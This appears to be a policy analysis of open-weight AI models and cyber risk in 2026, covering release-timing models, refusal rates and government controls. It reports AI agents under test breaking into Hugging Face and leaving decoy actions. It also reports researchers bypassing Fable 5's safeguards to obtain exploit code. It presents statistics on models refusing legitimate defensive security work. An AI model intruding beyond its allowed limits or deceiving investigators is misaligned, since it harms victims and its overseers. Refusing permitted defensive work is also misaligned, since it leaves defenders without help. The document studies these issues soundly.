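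Shortly before Black October he went further, writing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos by all measures, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. He called the opposing view a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail.

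After the events of October, Lambert (2026) revisited earlier warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in almost all the world's software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the others, and says the chaos has so far been confined to people who run large digital services.

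He largely stands by his prediction but is nervous about it and points out that he is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability but not collapse. His evidence against collapse includes Epoch's work on Firefox. A flaw in the browser harms nobody until an attacker also sets up a malicious page and brings people to it.

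Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true by the end of October, but the release of GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. Between April and September, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox, and the members of Project Glasswing fixed many more elsewhere. In April, those flaws were still there. The months of restricted access may be part of the reason GLM-5.3 did so little visible damage in its first month. If so, the lack of damage is partly evidence for withholding Mythos.

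A month is also a short test, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model and companies often discover break-ins long after they happen. Black October does not prove Lambert wrong either, because researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models and the best-documented attacks involved Claude. The strongest evidence against Lambert is Epoch's experiment, in which an open model did the whole task for $1,000. In June, Xiao and colleagues had needed Mythos to do just part of it.

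Lambert also thinks open models help to balance attack and defence, and he has a good example. In July, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Open models are more valuable to defenders when the safeguards on other models cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and that an open world needs "an open shield".

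Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, accepts that criminals with open models will do billions of dollars of damage, but argues that society can deal with this problem once it appears. It contrasts hacking with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. This argument is reasonable if the damage comes as a long series of separate losses, but it fails if a first attack could shut down hospitals or power supplies across a country. In either case, society would have to respond with better defences, because nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

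How long the bad period lasts depends on how quickly people can repair software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said PHP had been fixed slowly and by hand, and that this would not work for the flaws still to come. Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse before they improved and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders also have the advantage in the end, but the model assumes that they close every flaw they find, and in October many defenders could not.

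## July 2026: a calculation of whom withholding a model delays

Whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview in April depends partly on who had to wait because of it. Commey offers a way to calculate this for any model that both attackers and defenders could use, starting from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable another way. An intelligence agency might steal the weights or already have a similar model, while a volunteer who maintains free software might have to wait for the public release, so the restriction would delay the volunteer more.

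### Three groups and four policies

Commey's calculation has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the resources to look for a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries do not, and they misuse a model only if it is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks. Most small groups with bad intentions count as opportunists, though a rich gang would count as sophisticated.

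The developer can keep the model on its own servers (controlled access), give it to selected defenders and publish the weights later (a defender-first window), publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove the safeguards but that some opportunists will still be deterred by them.

### What release adds to each group

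Commey assumes that while the developer withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, their rates add up. A group that would steal the model at a rate of 0.3 a year and get a rival's version at 0.4 a year has a total rate of 0.7 a year.

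If the developer publishes the weights, everyone has the model immediately. Suppose it adds q units of capability to a group. Compared with withholding, release then adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability after t years, because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still be without it.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 13 months on average to find a substitute (a rate of 0.95 a year), and defenders take about 17 months (0.70 a year). The model is worth 1.10 units to the adversaries and 0.95 to the defenders. All these figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they give the following gains from release.

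| Time after release | Gain to sophisticated adversaries | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 3 months | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

After a year, release has helped defenders slightly more than adversaries, because by then more of the adversaries would have found a substitute. Over periods shorter than about seven months, it helps adversaries more. Two people could therefore accept all of Commey's numbers and still disagree about whom release helps, because they are considering different time periods.

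Opportunists with no substitute have a λ of zero, so they gain the full amount at every date. This quantifies Shevlane and Dafoe's point that publication makes the most difference to people who could use a capability but not get it for themselves. By that reasoning, publishing weights can help small groups more than states, whether those groups are extortionists or volunteers who fix software.

The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to both sides, but defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release has added 0.82 units to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. The example might describe a field in which a few large companies do nearly all the defending and have good models of their own.

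### When release beats control

None of this shows whether the developer should publish. Commey also derives a threshold rate of adversary substitution, above which release is better than control. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose that sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm, with future harm discounted, if they had the capability from today. Suppose also that if they could never find a substitute, control would be a net 60 units better than release, counting the defensive work that control prevents. In practice adversaries do find substitutes, so a share of the 100 units of harm happens under control too. That share is λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. Control loses its advantage when the share reaches 60%. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, that happens when λ is 0.525,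 or when adversaries take about 23 months on average to find a substitute. If control had started 90 units ahead, the average would have to fall to about four months before release became the better choice.

In general, if θ is control's initial advantage divided by the harm from sophisticated adversaries, the threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ). It exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If control starts 110 units ahead, no rate of substitution is high enough to make release better, because at least 10 of those units come from something other than delaying sophisticated adversaries, such as keeping the model from opportunists. There is also no threshold if release is already better when adversaries have no substitute, perhaps because it brings large economic benefits.

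Evidence that a hostile state already has an equivalent model therefore removes one reason for withholding, but it does not settle whether to publish, because the reasons that concern everybody else remain. Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). She thinks the best argument for restricting such models is that a growing number of people could carry out sophisticated attacks, which elite state hackers can do already. She still opposes the restrictions because she expects them to slow defenders more than attackers, as she says export controls on cryptography did in the 1990s.

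### How often a head start succeeds

A defender-first window protects nobody until the selected defenders have used the model to find flaws and installed the fixes. They have to finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

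where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that somebody has won it before the window closes.

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, so deployment takes almost five months on average. The table below is illustrative arithmetic. The middle column replaces Commey's adversary rate with 2.18, an average wait of 5.5 months. That is the midpoint of AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. In the last column, defenders also need only a month.

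| Length of window | Substitute in 13 months, deployment in 5 | Substitute in 5.5 months, deployment in 5 | Substitute in 5.5 months, deployment in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 9% | 36% |
| 3 months | 42% | 37% | 82% |
| 6 months | 60% | 48% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 53% | 85% |

A two-week window usually fails, no matter how slow the adversaries are, because most defenders have not finished by then. On the middle column's figures, waiting longer than six months gains little. Faster deployment improves the odds far more than a longer window does, which supports Commey's advice that developers end a window when patches have been tested and systems protected, instead of on a set date.

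The formula describes one typical defender, but real defenders vary widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital that needs a year on average would beat adversaries with a 5.5-month wait only 31% of the time, even with an unlimited window.

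### A rival calculation without substitutes

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about such windows in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model the choice as a game in which a developer first decides how long to give defenders exclusive access. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The attacker must either find a flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install.

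Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. For example, an attempt to write an exploit succeeds 26% of the time with Mythos Preview and 14% with Opus 4.6, so getting a working exploit takes 3.8 weeks on average with the first and 7.1 with the second. Adding up the average times for each step gives the following results for a race over a single flaw.

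| Who uses which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender ends up hardly better off. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which brings the frequency back to 0.27. When they varied the success rates to reflect their uncertainty, some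 period of exclusive access was best in 80–95% of cases for each new model.

The principle seems better supported than the number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the success rates from benchmark results, rather than measuring them. They also had to assume a cost to the developer for each week of delay, because no public data exist. For Mythos Preview, some delay was best at every cost they tried, but the best length varied. It also fell from 24 weeks to 12 when the two sides fought over one flaw instead of two.

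They differ most from Commey in assuming that the attacker cannot get a substitute while the window is open. If adversaries take 5.5 months on average to find one, they have a 63% chance of having it within 24 weeks. Even at Commey's slower baseline rate, the chance is 35%. GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, appeared in August 2026, before a 24-week window starting in early April would have closed in late September. Mozilla's Firefox fixes show that a window can still protect people if a rival cuts it short, but the developer cannot guarantee how long it will last.

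### Which policy wins

Commey combines these effects into a single score for each policy. The benefits of access to the model raise the score, and harm from attackers and opportunists lowers it. That harm rises more than proportionally as adversaries' lead over defenders grows. Publishing weights also carries a one-off penalty, because nobody can recall them. The baseline scores, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

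| Policy | Harm from opportunists per year | Cost of not being able to recall the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, but 1.72 years later | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

Controlled access does badly despite preventing almost all opportunistic misuse, because Commey assumes that it brings fewer benefits and gives defenders less than a fifth of the reach they would have with open weights. Safeguards do well, even though experts can remove them, because they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work only 13% less effective. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the calculation capped the window at two years.

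The baseline is only one guess, so Commey repeated the calculation for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then again with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Larger part of 91.8% | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | Smaller part of 91.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
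| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities. Controlled access comes out ahead four times as often in the widest ranges as in the narrowest, so someone who wanted to support either openness or control could choose ranges that do so.

Within the reference ranges, the result depends more on how much harm opportunists would do than on how quickly spies and organised criminals find another model. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% where it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversary substitution goes from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest. It also falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of access rise.

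### Four assumptions

Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. On the baseline figures, this gives a 30% chance that after a year the adversaries have a substitute and the defenders don't, and a 19% chance of the reverse. But if the first good substitute is an open model, everyone can download it on the same day and both gaps disappear. The assumption also leaves out the possibility that giving defenders access first creates new routes to the withheld model, since each extra organisation with early access might leak it.

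A constant rate implies that a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in the thirtieth, if none has appeared by then. With a 5.5-month average, adversaries would have a 17% chance of getting one within a month. This is reasonable for theft, since LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week, but not for a rival that has to train its own model. If the substitute always took exactly 5.5 months, a six-month window would succeed 68% of the time instead of 48%. The formula therefore undervalues windows when rivals need months to catch up and nobody steals the weights.

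In the model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, but real substitutes are good at some tasks and poor at others. AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on a long intrusion than on short tasks, so how long an attacker must wait for an adequate substitute depends on the planned attack. Access can also depend on hardware. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. Commey tested a case in which groups need time to put published weights to use. In that case, immediate release is better than a defender-first window only if defenders get the weights working sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

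The most important assumption is the penalty for being unable to recall the weights, because that is where a catastrophe would enter the calculation. If it rises from 0.38 to about 0.73, controlled access overtakes immediate safeguarded release at the baseline, and a larger rise would put it ahead of the defender-first window too. The analyst has to supply this figure, and the formulas provide no way to check it. Someone who thinks that a model's weights might help a small group start a pandemic would enter a far higher number than someone thinking about stolen passwords. The discount rate, which Commey did not vary, also matters. At 0.35 a year, harm five years away counts for only 17% as much as the same harm today.

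The model is therefore more useful for analyzing hacking, where defenders can repair most of the damage, than for analyzing attacks in which a single success could kill thousands of people. Conclusions about those attacks depend almost entirely on a number that the model does not provide.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, leaving a record of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company used its own AI agents to work out what the intruders had done, which login credentials they had touched and which of their actions were decoys.

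Hugging Face first tried two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

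On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in had happened during an evaluation of its models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI announced the same day that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. The announcement came eight days after the attack ended, even though OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to hurry. Hugging Face did not have to wait for permission to use a published model.

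This is a real case of delayed defence, though not quite the kind in Commey's formulas. Hugging Face already had access to the hosted models but lacked permission to use them for this job. Unlike most victims, it also had the servers and experts to run a large model itself. Commey points out that the incident does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in, and the agents that carried it out were running in a test with reduced safeguards, not on an ordinary customer's account. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

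Commey lists the frequency of such refusals among the things that nobody has measured well. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) provides some evidence from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In 2,390 exchanges between these defenders and AI models, the models refused outright 12.2% of the time. The rate was 18.9% for responding to an incident, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences. Refusals were 2.7 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the students had explained that they were defending. Campbell published these results in March, so they describe older models. A refusal rate also does not show how long a defender was delayed, since a student might only have had to rephrase the question.

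Newer models still refuse some defensive work. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol would complete a security review of the newsletter team's own open-source project. Governments can also delay defenders. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

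The feature that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to criminals. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, though CAISI had found that it refused most openly malicious requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Commey suggests two ways to help defenders in an emergency without publishing a model. A hospital network or national response team could keep an approved model on its own servers, or a developer could let identified responders switch off some safeguards for a particular case, with a record of what they do. Anthropic now offers something close to the second through a programme for verified defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. Either arrangement would probably have met Hugging Face's need, but only if the company had set it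 up before July.

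## 2025 and 2026: what governments and developers chose to restrict, release and defend

### Strategies proposed in 2025

In Commey's view, a developer can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. Several writers had already argued in 2025 about what governments should do during such a delay, and whether they should accept the spread at all.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed nonproliferation, modelled on how governments keep fissile material and nerve agents from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect the weights of their most capable models from theft and build safeguards into the models they host. For rival states, the three relied mainly on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that could give another a decisive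 advantage. Nonproliferation is therefore the part of their plan that deals with small groups, and it relies on the threshold reading, because it would be pointless if such groups could never cause mass harm even with the best model.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, disagreed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argued that the cost of matching a new capability falls so quickly that governments could contain it only by controlling more and more people and computers. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences. Unlike a defender-first window, this buffer doesn't have to be granted by anyone, because latecomers always need time to catch up. Toner also relies on the threshold reading, but expects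 the threshold to be crossed eventually. The weakness of her approach is that the buffer may be short. AISI's estimate for hacking in July 2026 was four to seven months, which is enough time for a software company to fix a lot of code, but a health service that needs years to expand vaccine production would have to start long before the dangerous model exists.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments could hardly enforce nonproliferation, and that trying would leave society dependent on a few companies, any of which could fail. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whoever causes it. They would put most defences outside the model, because a request often doesn't reveal what the output is for. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a salesman or a fraudster, and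 the recipient's email provider is better placed to judge. This approach works less well for an engineered virus than for fraud, because the outside defence might be a vaccine nobody has made. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model alone would enable anyone to cause mass harm, and worry more about the gap between ordinary people and whoever controls AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to favour technologies that help defence, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. He argues that people who can protect themselves cheaply have less need for a powerful state to protect them. Bostrom's preventive policing takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping people safe by watching them. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin adds an emergency measure that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large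 AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could authorise either all the machines or none, so no government could exempt itself.

In the invented example from the start, a tool raises a small group's capability from 1 unit to 100, and mass harm requires 50. The four strategies are meant to change different parts of that example.

| Strategy | What it tries to do in the example | Reading it relies on |
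|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Keep the group below 50 | Threshold |
| Adaptation buffers | Raise the requirement above 100 before the group gets there | Threshold, with a deadline |
| Resilience | Raise the requirement, while doubting that the tool alone gets anyone to 100 | Mostly the gap in power |
| Defensive technology | Raise the requirement and let the group keep its 100 | Threshold and gap together |

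Three of the four depend on defences that somebody can build in time. Most government decisions in 2026 were about access instead.

### The June directive and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It also set up a clearing house for agencies to share information about software flaws.

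Ten days later the Commerce Department intervened much more forcefully. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

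The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero, and the directive kept people from using a hosted model for work that a rival's model could already do. This is Anthropic's own account, however, and it had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Officials may also have feared that the same method would get something more dangerous out of Fable 5, which nobody could have ruled out on the first day.

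The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable resumed the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and computing power for tests.

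Companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass Amazon reported would have scored very low on it.

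On 4 August, the White House told the leading AI companies about its plans for routine model testing. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and companies could disagree with the administration about which abilities count as the most advanced. Xinhua reports that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

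The exemption is backwards, because the release of an open model can't be reversed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and change its safeguards, but testers get only one chance with an open model. The best defence of the exemption is that American open models were well behind the closed ones in early August, so testing them would have burdened small developers for little benefit. That defence weakens as open models catch up. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which a voluntary framework for American companies would not have covered even without the exemption.

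### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The exemption followed a lobbying campaign. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and the administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Much of the alarm was about competition with China. Kimi K3 was less impressive at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in tests by the American and British governments, it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

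Microsoft organised an open letter in reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By early August 235 companies had signed it, by the count in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The letter argues that open models let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying the highest prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they want the government to respond to demonstrated harms rather than assume that closed systems are safer. They say defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They also argue that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them would expose everyone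 to those failures.

Amodei answered within days in a post that Anthropic published. He denied ever wanting a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worries about misuse by attackers, and thinks open weights probably do matter there. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would address neither danger, because such a ban is unlikely to cover terrorists and criminals.

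He instead supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree to them. He thinks it might agree to tests for biological weapons risks, since those weapons threaten everyone.

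The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a general ban, and both would deal with improper copying through targeted legal action. They differ over what to assume when evidence is lacking. The signatories assume that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where he expects defence to take far longer than attack. If he is right about biology, the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, which makes it dangerous to wait for one before acting. The letter's approach is easier to defend for hacking, because most attacks are small enough to learn from.

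The mandatory testing Amodei proposes could restrict open models more than closed ones. A closed model that fails can still be sold with stronger filters, but an open one might have to stay unpublished unless its developer finds a safeguard that users cannot remove. Anthropic and the consultancy AE Studio have been working on one possible safeguard, training a model in separable modules. Amodei's proposal also rests on a forecast about biological risk. The 2025 laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for novices, though it used models that are now old.

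The arguments largely match the commercial interests of the companies making them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can run, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that stricter rules for open models would help them. Limits on chip sales and on copying would also help them by holding back their cheapest competitors. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang campaigned for open models, gains chip customers when thousands of companies run models instead of a few. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers that models run on. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models that others paid to train. Cinder, Fishman's company, also signed.

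Some companies had interests on both sides. OpenAI warned officials about powerful open models two days before the date of the letter, signed the letter later, and warned about such models again on 17 August after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Eight of the eleven launch partners in Glasswing signed, if Amazon counts for its cloud division. These companies had early access to the most restricted model in the world while asking the government not to restrict open ones. The two positions are consistent, since a large security company profits from both, but that interest makes the letter weak evidence about what an understaffed hospital needs.

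### Z.ai's delay and Beijing's draft rules

On 14 August Z.ai said it would wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time, selected security partners would test the model in controlled environments and Z.ai would strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers, Axios reports. It acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public. It then published them as planned.

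In *GLM-5.3*, the description that accompanies the weights, Z.ai says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had taken the base model behind GLM-5.2 and trained it further, mostly on programming and long tasks. Z.ai's restriction had an end date from the start, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to approved users for as long as they choose. By Commey's formula, a two-week head start usually fails, but it may still have helped projects whose maintainers got a warning and acted on it. The description page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many of those must be repeat or automated, so this is not a count of users, but it indicates how little Z.ai could achieve by changing its mind later.

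Z.ai may not be free to do the same again. In early July Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, President Xi called for openness in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against focusing only on the call for openness.

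On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to their export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they would prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds for AI models that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Foreign customers could still use certain models through a website or a paid connection. The draft would thus push Chinese developers from open weights towards hosted access, which also lets them and the Chinese state see and cut off foreign users. Consultation closed on 15 November. The rules were still a draft two days later, but exporters have had to register transfers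 of the listed technologies since October. ChinaTalk notes that the authorities have yet to settle what counts as exporting a model.

Chinese companies acted before the proposed export ban was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Removing a skill should be a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals is left with a model less capable of attacking. How much more durable is unclear. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skills by further training an existing model, so a well-funded group might restore a missing skill in the same way, though this would be much harder for a lone attacker.

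### What Washington wanted in November

By late November the White House described its policy on open models as "strong support", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. That support is for American models; the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the idea had much backing or would become a formal rule.

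The idea responds to a shift in the market toward open models. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes these figures from a congressional report. The report suggests that they understate the trend because they leave out companies that run a model on their own servers. They may instead overstate it, since people who use a service for comparing models probably care more than most about price.

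The report came from two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and give American developers of open models more computing power. Uren likes the second idea but finds the report vague about the security risk of using a Chinese model. DoorDash told the chairs that it treats all output from Chinese models as untrusted. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

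Disclosure would put pressure on Airbnb but not on an extortionist. Like the two chairs' proposals, it addresses economic dependence and has little to do with whether small groups can do great harm. The chairs also have limited time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take over the committees in January. A new version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills the Democrats may take up, would require developers to report more safety incidents and submit to audits when AI helps to build its successors.

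### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Those who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the paperwork, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to foreign developers who offer a model in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027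 to comply.

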